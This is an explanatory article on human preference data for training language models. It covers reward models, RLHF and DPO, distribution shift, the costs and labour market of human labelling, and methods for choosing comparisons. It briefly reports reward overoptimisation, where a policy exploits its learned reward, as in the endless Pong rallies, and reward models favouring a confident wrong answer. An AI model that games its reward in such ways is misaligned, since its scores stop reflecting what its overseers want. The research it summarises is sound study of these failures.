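# Human preference data for training AI: its cost, its coverage and its limits outside the training distribution

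## What is preference data, and how does it train a model?

Preference data consists of records in which a judge, usually a person, says which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it in the later stages of training. A language model first learns to continue a passage of text by training on a very large body of writing, but this alone does not make it follow instructions or refuse a dangerous request. Developers have no formula that a computer could use to identify a good answer, so they pay people to judge examples and then adjust the model to produce more responses like the ones the judges chose. The judges see only a small sample of the requests that the model will later receive, so its behaviour on other requests depends on how well the learned judgement applies outside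 that sample.

### One comparison

The basic record contains a prompt, two responses and a choice between them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, released a public dataset of such records along with the instructions given to annotators. One example in the instructions uses the prompt "Who won the Euro 2024", about the football championship. The first response names Spain as the winner, on 13 July in Munich. The second names England, on 14 July in Berlin. Spain won on 14 July in Berlin, so the first response contains two errors and the second contains one. Annotators should still rank the first higher, because the user asked who won.

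Annotators record their choice on a six-point scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so they cannot declare a tie, though they can mark both responses as invalid. Three to five people judge each pair independently and justify their choice in a sentence or two. Wang and colleagues keep the three judgements that agree most, average them and round the result, so judgements of −2, −2 and −1 would become −2.

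Most developers then discard the strength of the preference. For an early assistant from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Lambert says in a course lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, that almost everyone trains on binary labels. In this form, the football record becomes a prompt with one response marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The chosen response only has to beat the alternative, and both may be wrong, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the accompanying textbook.

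Judges could instead write the ideal answer, but writing is harder than judging. In Lambert's example, a reader can pick the better of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish without being able to write either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme example, a robot with many joints and a non-human body, whose movements a person can recognise as right but cannot demonstrate. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) identifies another weakness of written answers. A model that learns by imitating them isn't taught that inventing a fact is a worse mistake than picking a different synonym.

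Judges could instead score each response separately. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also replaced the human judge with a program that used the true scores, which removed human inconsistency. Learning from comparisons still worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the true scores varied so widely in size. On Atari video games, neither method was consistently better.

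A single preference label combines judgments about accuracy, tone, length and taste, and it does not show how each one affected the choice. Lambert argues that people's preferences also shift with time and with the framing of the question, which the label does not record either.

### From choices to scores

Judges disagree often enough that a model of their choices has to predict probabilities. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, found that their trained labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The usual way to handle this is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r, which depends on the prompt x, and assumes that

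P(A preferred to B) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, and Bai and colleagues put a gap of 1 at about 174 points on the Elo scale that chess players use.

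The formula depends only on the gap between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so a score has no absolute meaning. The formula also makes assumptions that people can violate. It gives each response one score, which assumes that no judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) state this restriction explicitly in *The Importance of Online Data*. When the gap is large, the formula predicts a near-certain choice, but people sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, which caps any prediction at 95%.

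A reward model is a neural network that computes the score. Developers usually start from a language model and replace its last layer, which would predict the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to make this loss as small as possible on average over the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response 1 point below. The largest corrections therefore come from pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order.

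Ouyang and colleagues got more comparisons from each prompt by asking labellers to rank four to nine responses at once. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, which overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled the pairs as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned peculiarities of its training examples and became less accurate on new ones. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved the problem.

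Bai and colleagues compared reward models' predicted probabilities with the judges' actual choices. The probabilities matched the choices very closely for a model trained only on judgements of helpfulness. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident. The researchers claimed this accuracy only for data like the training data and within the range of scores they had tested.

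### Training the language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the reward model to train the language model. In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Ouyang and colleagues worked in three steps:

1. Labellers write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train the language model to imitate them. The result is the starting model for what follows.
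2. The starting model writes several responses to each of a larger set of prompts. Labellers rank the responses, and the developers fit a reward model to the resulting comparisons.
3. The policy, at first a copy of the starting model, writes responses to further prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well and lowers that of the others.

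The policy does not simply chase the highest score. The third step maximises the average, over prompts x and the policy's own responses y, of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / πref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, πref(y | x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that training has made ten times as likely loses about 2.3β from its reward. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Stiennon and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer. It also keeps the policy's responses close to those the reward model was trained on. If the penalty is too weak, training can lead to overoptimisation, where higher scores no longer mean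 better responses.

The method is affordable because no person judges anything during the third step. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their system's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest. This also affects reliability, because almost every score that shapes the policy is for a response that no person has read.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known mathematical result about the RLHF objective. For any reward r, the best policy gives a response a probability proportional to πref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / πref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards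 for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen | x) / πref(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x) / πref(rejected | x)])

Developers can minimise this on stored comparisons, without generating text from the policy during training. The June 2026 review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* describes DPO as a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

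### Inputs unlike the labelled ones

A distribution here is the mix of inputs that a system receives, with their relative frequencies. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it later receives. Some shift occurs when users make new kinds of requests. RLHF also causes shift, because the policy changes during training and its responses become less like the ones that people compared.

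Christiano and colleagues found that when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what the task required. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this.

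Language model developers ask for on-policy data, which are comparisons between responses written by the model being trained or a closely related model. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week for about five weeks, each time using new judgements of the latest policies' responses. Their crowdworkers preferred the resulting models, but the researchers warn that crowdworker quality probably improved over the same period.

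Coverage describes how well the labelled prompts and responses represent those on which the learned judgement will be used. Song and colleagues formalise it by dividing the probability that a policy gives to a response by the probability that the source of the labelled responses gives to it, and asking how large this ratio can become. If a policy gives a response a 10% chance and the source writes it once in a million attempts, the ratio is 100,000, and the dataset probably contains no example of that response.

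Their main theorem shows that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the ratio stays bounded for every possible policy. For RLHF, the ratio only has to stay reasonably small for policies within a limited KL divergence of the starting model. RLHF draws responses from the policy as it trains, so it can detect and penalise drift. The DPO loss uses only stored responses, so it can fail to stop the policy from putting probability on others. Although the two methods share an objective in theory, they differ in how much labelled data they need and how varied it must be.

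No dataset covers everything, so developers also rely on extrapolation, which means correct judgement or behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs. These are inputs that are unlike the training data, not just absent from it. For example, Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Those customers used the same OpenAI service as the customers whose data was used in training, for much the same purposes. Such a test can reveal that a model has memorised its examples, but it gives little information about how the model handles new types of request.

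The unfamiliar element can be the prompt, the response or the judge, and good results with one are weak evidence about the others.

To test reward models on new prompts, Stiennon and colleagues trained them on summaries of Reddit posts and then applied them to summaries of news articles. The larger model agreed with human judges almost as often (66.5% of the time) as the judges agreed with one another (66.9%), though the task was still summarising English text.

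*New responses.* Bai and colleagues describe two replies to an ordinary request for help in understanding US presidential elections. One apologises for not knowing and suggests a web search. The other explains the Electoral College fluently but gets the numbers wrong, giving the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win). The reward models strongly favoured the wrong explanation. Bai and colleagues suggest that they may have failed because people wrote that explanation, while the training data contained only responses from models. Another possible explanation is that the reward models learned to favour confident detail from the labels themselves, since the crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

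Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the choices of new labellers. They divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers in the remaining group with 69.6%. The drop is small, but every labeller had passed the same screening test, so the result is better evidence about new individuals than about new populations.

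Distribution shift can also cause errors at different stages. A reward model may score an unfamiliar input incorrectly, as it did with the election answer. During training, a policy may drift towards responses that the reward model scores too highly, which is how the endless Pong rallies arose. The reward model is no longer used after training, but the policy may still misbehave in a situation that was absent from its training, even if every score it received was correct.

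### From robots to chatbots

The method was developed outside language. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to compare video clips one or two seconds long. With 900 comparisons, gathered in less than an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a scoring rule. Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to summaries in 2020. Judges preferred summaries from their smaller model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times its size trained only by imitation.

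Two papers in 2022 extended the method to general assistants. Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT by training GPT-3 on varied requests from OpenAI's customers, and labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of cases. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models. Some workers picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which was then used in training as an example to avoid.

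In 2026, human comparisons are one of several sources of training signal. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correct answers directly or automatically pair a correct answer with a wrong one. Developers also use AI feedback, in which a language model judges answers in place of a person. Sometimes the only human contribution is a rubric, a written list of criteria. Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

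Human judgement still has its clearest role in tasks where no answer can be checked for correctness. Wang and colleagues give the example of writing an engaging story, since no program can verify its pace, plot or creativity. They also observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, although these companies could have used the strongest available models instead.

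## What does a human judgement cost, and why?

At typical 2026 pay, a comparison costs roughly $15 if general raters make it and $170 if specialists do. Each comparison takes several people several minutes, the developer throws some of the work away, and the company that recruits the raters keeps about a third of the money.

### Time and pay

Wang and colleagues report that a rater for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset reads an average of 2,638 characters of conversation and two responses of 1,695 characters each. The total is about 6,000 characters, or 1,000 English words, which take around four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Raters also wrote a justification, and the instructions encouraged them to check facts online, so eight minutes is a reasonable guess for the whole task. The coding samples average about 7,500 characters, and code is slower to read than prose.

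Pay varies much more than reading time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the trade union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour. *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide from Mercor, which recruits people for this work, put hourly pay in early 2026 at $12 to $25 for entry-level work, including general rating of AI responses, and at $75 to $200 or more for experts.

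Advertised pay varies widely by field of expertise. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a median of $90 an hour for maths and science roles open to US residents, in the four weeks to 4 December 2026. In October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys and $170 to condensed matter physicists. Pay also varies by platform. In law, medicine and finance, the highest-paying platform on the rate card advertises a median of $300 an hour and the lowest-paying one $24. These are all advertised rates, so they may overstate what most workers earn.

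Some of the saving at the low end comes from workers' unpaid time. In the survey, 66% spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% received pay when no tasks were available. A worker with the median 29 paid hours and eight unpaid hours earns less than $12 an hour overall. Low prices can also affect the labels. Many workers have an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those workers said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A buyer could halve the price of a comparison by halving the time allowed, but raters would probably stop checking facts.

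### From wages to a price

The table works out the price of 100,000 usable comparisons, first for everyday requests and then for technical ones.

| | General raters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Time per judgement | 8 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Pay per hour | $20 | $90 |
| One judgement | $2.67 | $30 |
| Three judgements of each pair | $8 | $90 |
| Allowing for a fifth of comparisons discarded | $10 | $112.50 |
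| Price if the vendor keeps a third | $15 | $168.75 |
| 100,000 comparisons | $1.5 million | $16.9 million |
| Instructions and management | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | $1.65 million | $17.2 million |

The pay figures come from the ranges above, and three judgements is the minimum Wang and colleagues required. The vendor's share matches press reports about Mercor. The 20 minutes, the discarded fifth and the developer's own management costs are assumptions, and a real project could differ from them by a factor of two.

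Specialists cost about ten times as much because they earn 4.5 times as much per hour and take 2.5 times as long. The specialist project needs 125,000 hours of work, so finishing it in six weeks would take about 720 people working 29 hours a week, and that many specialists are hard to find. The general project needs 50,000 hours, or about 290 people on the same schedule.

Most of the assumptions multiply one another, so small changes compound. With one judgement per pair, the general price falls from $15 to $5. If each judgement also takes five minutes and is paid at $15 an hour, the price falls to just over $2.

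### What developers have bought

Dataset sizes are hard to compare because one prompt can produce a single comparison or dozens. For InstructGPT's reward model, Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors' rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. Each prompt had four to nine responses, so the rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

Ranking several responses together reduces the reading time per pair. A rater needs about 12 minutes to read nine responses of HelpSteer3's average length, and ranking them produces 36 pairs, or one for every 20 seconds of reading. However, these pairs are largely redundant, because the eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the order of all nine responses.

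Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert counts 14 stages in that collection. Even at $5 each, a million comparisons would cost $5 million.

HelpSteer3-Preference is smaller, at 40,476 comparisons, but each has three to five judgements. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, so each contributed on average about 20 to 30 of the judgements used in the published data. At eight minutes a judgement, the vendors had to recruit and prepare a new person for every three or four hours of usable work. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and coding annotators needed software engineering experience. At the prices in the table, the 13,775 science and coding comparisons would cost about $2.3 million and the 18,638 general ones about $280,000.

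Lambert describes a smaller purchase, a typical contract of about $500,000 that runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries. At the table's prices, that would buy about 33,000 general comparisons or 3,000 specialist ones. The buyer and the vendor first agree on long instructions full of special cases. They spend the first weeks correcting misunderstandings, and the buyer can expect to throw out a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. The buyer's team hopes the data will improve its model by week four or five. If it doesn't, the deliveries continue anyway, and raters keep comparing responses from a model the team has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data they never use in a final model, and regards this as a normal cost of the business.

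Other costs do not appear in the contract price. The buyer's engineers must have their training and testing software ready before the first delivery, or they will notice problems too late to correct them. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Many teams that are new to RLHF avoid these problems by using AI feedback or a ready-made reward model.

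### Where the money goes

Mercor, founded in 2023, shows how large this business has become. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Mercor's revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October.

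Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article based on The Information's reporting. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects it to reach 56% by 2030, as it grows and its mix of business changes.

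Two other reports fit these figures. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) says that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each. That would come to nearly $1.5 billion a year. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Mercor claimed $2 billion in annual revenue in July, so contractor pay would be about 73% of revenue.

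Only part of this money pays for comparisons. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, follows a former content marketer who took work with Mercor. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. The project stopped two days after she joined. Her next assignment was closer to preference work. She assessed the tone of chatbot conversations and how well the chatbot followed instructions.

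### Does labelling cost more than computing?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated that labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computing for leading models in 2024. For labelling, they added up the estimated revenues of major data companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. For computing, they added up the reported costs of training six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

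The labelling total is too broad to show what preference data cost. It includes everything the vendors sold, such as written answers and problems with checkable solutions, even to customers who had no part in the six models. If comparisons made up less than a third of the vendors' revenue, they cost less than the computing, even on Zhu and Kang's figures.

The computing total is too narrow because it covers only the final training run of each model, leaving out experiments, failed runs and the cost of building data centres. If a developer spent twice as much on earlier runs as on the final one, the ratio would fall from 3.1 to about 1. Revenue from outside vendors also leaves out the raters that AI companies employ directly, and including them would raise the ratio.

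Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the labelling increase largely to Mercor and do not expect such growth to continue. But Mercor was too small to raise the companies' combined total that much. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue was $34.6 million at the end of 2024, whereas Scale AI took in about $870 million that year. The 88-fold figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which one company starting from almost nothing can greatly increase.

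Zhu and Kang's two case studies assume a price of $100 for each piece of data. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 training samples. Having people label them all would have cost $14 million, compared with $500,000 for computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used 600 samples, which would have cost $60,000 to label, compared with $360 for computing. Zhu and Kang point out that labelling would still cost more than computing if the true price were $10. But both computing figures cover only a late stage of training that started from an existing model, and the samples were not preference comparisons.

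Kandpal and Raffel (2025) reach even higher ratios in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, but for a different cost. They estimate that paying people to write all the text that 64 language models were trained on would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training itself. Developers mostly do not pay for that text, so these ratios are a poor guide to their labelling costs.

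The estimate therefore suggests that AI companies' spending on human-made data is comparable to the cost of a final training run. It does not show that preference labels cost more than computing.

### The cost of disagreement

Developers pay for extra judgements to reduce the errors behind disagreements like those among Ouyang and colleagues' labellers, who agreed about 73% of the time. Suppose that every pair has a better response, and that each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

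p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

which gives p ≈ 0.84. A majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 93%. Tripling the number of judgements therefore cuts the error rate from 16% to 7%. Five raters would reach 97%, at five times the price of one.

Collecting three judgements of each pair and taking the majority vote may be a poor use of money when training a reward model. The number of labels needed to detect a weak pattern is proportional to 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the probability that a label is right. Raters who are right 84% of the time must therefore supply about 2.2 times as many labels as perfect raters. Majority votes that are right 93% of the time reduce this to 1.35 times as many labels, but each vote uses three judgements, so the total is about four times as many judgements. If new prompts and responses cost nothing, single judgements of new pairs would teach the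 model nearly twice as much for the same rater time. Repeated judgements are more useful in test data, where a wrong label can make a good model look bad, and they help a vendor find careless raters.

The calculation also depends on errors being independent and equally likely on every pair. If all raters agreed on 46% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would still agree 73% of the time overall, but a majority of three would be no more accurate than one rater. In practice, raters probably find some pairs easy and others close to a toss-up, so the benefit of voting lies between these two cases.

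Raters can also make the same mistake. If most of them prefer a confident tone, they will agree on a confident wrong answer, and collecting more votes won't correct it. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers without giving them the screening test, and these labellers agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more often than the screened group.

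Raters sometimes disagree because their values differ. Suppose 60% of people want an answer about a risky sport to begin with a warning, and 40% find the warning patronising. Two careful raters picked at random would agree only 52% of the time, and better training would not change that. A majority of a three-person panel would favour the warning 65% of the time, and a majority of a 101-person panel would favour it about 98% of the time. The larger panel costs more and gives a more consistent label, but that label doesn't show that 40% of people disagree.

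To separate mistakes from differences in values, a developer can show raters a fact they may have missed, or give them the same pair again some weeks later. People tend to correct mistakes but repeat choices that reflect their values. These checks require more judgements, so dropping the disputed comparisons is cheaper. Wang and colleagues removed any comparison on which even the three closest judgements differed by more than two points. They reasoned that such a task was either too subjective or had led annotators to miss something important, so their rule removes differences in values along with mistakes.

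This filtering also makes the remaining data look more reliable. Wang and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They credit this partly to strict recruitment and partly to removing outlying judgements and disputed comparisons.

The choice of vendor can affect labels too. Scale AI's annotators tended to call one response "better", while those from Translated, which handled the multilingual samples, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. If the difference comes from training, adding more raters from the same vendor would not remove it.

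### Why developers keep paying

A developer that has bought 100,000 comparisons usually needs more for its next model. The old judgements are still correct, but the new model may no longer write the kinds of responses they cover. For example, raters may have marked down an early model for inventing book titles. If its successor has stopped doing this, it learns little from those comparisons, and they do not cover the subtler mistakes it makes instead.

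Lambert describes two main challenges of preference data. It is costly and difficult to collect, and it needs to be on-policy, meaning that it compares the model's own responses. He cites research in which such comparisons worked better for RLHF than public datasets that pool responses from many popular models. He also says that this need is not well documented, and there is some evidence that older labels remain useful. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT came from models trained only by imitation, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

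Public datasets age in the same way. The responses in HelpSteer3-Preference came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, and NVIDIA released the dataset in March 2025. A developer who uses it at the end of 2026 is training on judgements of responses from models more than two years old.

Other parts of the investment last longer. Developers can reuse prompts and rater instructions, and Lambert notes that answers written by people do not have to match the current model. But this saves little compared with the cost of having people read and judge new responses. At the table's prices, before management costs, a developer that collects 100,000 general comparisons every quarter would spend about $6 million a year. The same number of comparisons by specialists would cost about $68 million a year.

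The developer also has to time its purchase well. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and the developer must book raters for maths and coding well in advance. If a new model is late, the developer may be unable to postpone the work, and the raters will compare responses from the old model instead.

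## Can better-chosen or machine-made labels replace most human ones?

Better-chosen or machine-made labels can probably replace most human ones on familiar tasks. In direct tests, models trained on a language model's judgements did about as well as models trained on people's, at a small fraction of the price. In one simulated experiment, choosing comparisons more carefully cut the number needed by a factor of ten. But most of these savings apply to prompts that a developer already has, and both methods help much less with kinds of request that nobody has collected.

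### What more labels buy

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) as showing that even a large increase in preference data brought insignificant gains. The earlier paper did find limits, but mainly in training the policy.

Hou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on more than 200,000 prompts, using a fixed reward model to score its answers. The scores rose throughout training, but results on maths and coding tests improved quickly at first and then barely moved. The extra prompts came with no new human judgements, so this result is better evidence about the limits of a fixed reward model than about the value of labels.

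Hou and colleagues trained reward models on up to 11,000 maths questions with 5 to 40 solutions each, then tested how well the models picked the best of several new solutions. The models improved with more questions and with more solutions per question, but for a dataset of a given size, more questions helped more. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost in a straight line as the number of questions grew.

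Maths answers are right or wrong, so labels for them contain less disagreement than ordinary preference labels. On AlignBench, a test of Chinese-language chat, policies trained with a larger reward model did worse than those trained with a smaller one. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model had learned the noise in its preference labels.

Adding poor data can be useless or harmful. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell as the share of newly collected prompts in policy training rose from 10% to 20% and then 50%, and concludes that good prompts are scarce. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) added 12 million unchecked comparisons from public datasets to a small, carefully filtered set, but the resulting reward model was no better than the one trained on the small set alone.

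### Choosing which pairs to judge

Many comparisons are almost useless for training a reward model. Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks whether a passage about water in food expresses a positive or a negative sentiment. Choosing between the responses "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." provides no useful information, but choosing between "positive" and "Neutral" does.

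Their baseline was offline RLHF, in which developers collect every comparison from the starting model before training begins. Their alternative works through the prompts in batches of 64:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. A program finds the two responses whose comparison would be most informative and sends them to the judge.
3. The reward model updates on the 64 new choices.
4. The policy updates using the new reward model, and the next batch begins.

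The second step needs a measure of uncertainty, which a single predicted probability does not provide. A prediction of 50% could mean that two responses are equally good, or that the reward model has no basis for choosing. Asghari and colleagues therefore attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each combining a fixed random part with a part that learns from the choices. The networks agree when the data settle a question, but otherwise their random parts still have an effect and they disagree.

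If all 100 networks predict 50%, the variance of their predictions is zero, and the networks agree that either response is equally likely to be preferred. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a judgement would show which half is closer to the truth. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, and the program picks the pair with the highest variance. The extra networks increase the size of the reward model by less than 5%.

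Continuous updating also caused earlier versions of the method to collapse after improving for a while. The training signal for a response was the predicted probability that it would beat its rival, minus one half, so training raised the model's chance of producing the predicted winner as strongly as it lowered its chance of producing the loser. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to every signal, which made the increase slightly stronger than the decrease and prevented the collapse.

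The full method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. If general comparisons cost $15 each, that would reduce the cost from $3 million to less than $300,000. Earlier work on choosing comparisons had reported gains of two to five times. Some of the improvement comes from the continuous updating, since a version that picked pairs at random also beat the offline method.

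A simulator, rather than people, judged all of these comparisons. It scored both responses with a reward model that was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, and trained on real human feedback. It then picked the winner by a random draw weighted by the Bradley–Terry formula. The simulator had one consistent set of preferences and made only random errors. Real raters are less consistent, so the gain could be smaller with them. The simulator also judged the final results, so the experiment measured how quickly a model could learn to produce responses that the simulator favored.

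The test prompts also came from the same collection as the training prompts. Asghari and colleagues shuffled 202,000 prompts from an internal collection and set aside 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test. The test therefore can't show whether the result holds for kinds of requests missing from that collection.

The paper also reports a 1,000-fold gain, but this is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's results,

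win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants estimated for each method. Extending the curves suggests that the new method with 1 million comparisons would match the offline method with 1 billion. The training collection contained 200,000 prompts, so the offline curve runs about 5,000 times past the data.

The projection is sensitive to b. Under this formula, the gain grows from 10-fold at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000-fold at 1 million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the old one. If b were 1.9 times as large, the gain at 1 million would be about 340-fold.

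Using the method with people would also change how developers buy labels. Each batch depends on the judgements from the previous one, so weekly deliveries from a vendor would be far too slow. Collecting 20,000 comparisons would take about 313 rounds, or 42 hours at eight minutes a round, provided that at least 64 raters are always ready to start. A million comparisons would take 87 days without a break.

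#### When exploration fails

Other methods for choosing comparisons can waste judgements in less obvious ways. Many are optimistic, meaning they favour responses that might turn out to be very good. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how this can fail with only three possible responses. One is good and the other two are equally poor, but the system does not yet know how either poor response compares with the good one. Optimism leads it to sample the two poor responses, and the judge compares them with each other. That comparison does not show how either compares with the good response, so the system samples them again.

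Li and Yan prove that one such method has at least a 16% chance of staying stuck for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the largest possible reward to the KL penalty β. If that ratio is 10, it can stay stuck for about 11,000 rounds. To fix this, they compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and they prove that this works in a simplified setting with a fixed list of responses and no prompts.

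Several methods try to widen coverage by adding a bonus to the reward, meant to encourage the policy to try unusual responses. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove that with the usual KL penalty, a common form of this bonus does not change which policies training produces. With some other penalties, it favours responses that the starting model already writes often. They propose a bonus that explicitly favours responses the starting model rarely writes, and in their experiments the policy did sample more of them.

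Asghari and colleagues' method does not use such a bonus, but it can only choose among responses that the policy writes. A response with a one in 1,000 chance of being written on each attempt has about a 1.6% chance of appearing in 16 attempts. The method also takes its prompts as given, so it can improve the coverage of responses but not of situations. Asghari and colleagues leave the choice of prompts to future work, along with long conversations and AI agents that carry out tasks.

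### Asking a model instead of a person

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most direct comparisons of AI feedback with human labels, and it used Google's PaLM 2 models. The judging model received instructions, such as a definition of a good summary, then the original text, two candidate summaries and a request for the number of the better one.

Lee and colleagues used the probabilities that the judge model gave to "1" and "2" as the label, such as 60% to 40%, rather than just the number it wrote. Because the order of the two candidates affected the choice, they swapped them, asked again and averaged the results. The largest judge picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest in 56%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing usually brought its choices closer to people's.

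#### What a machine label costs

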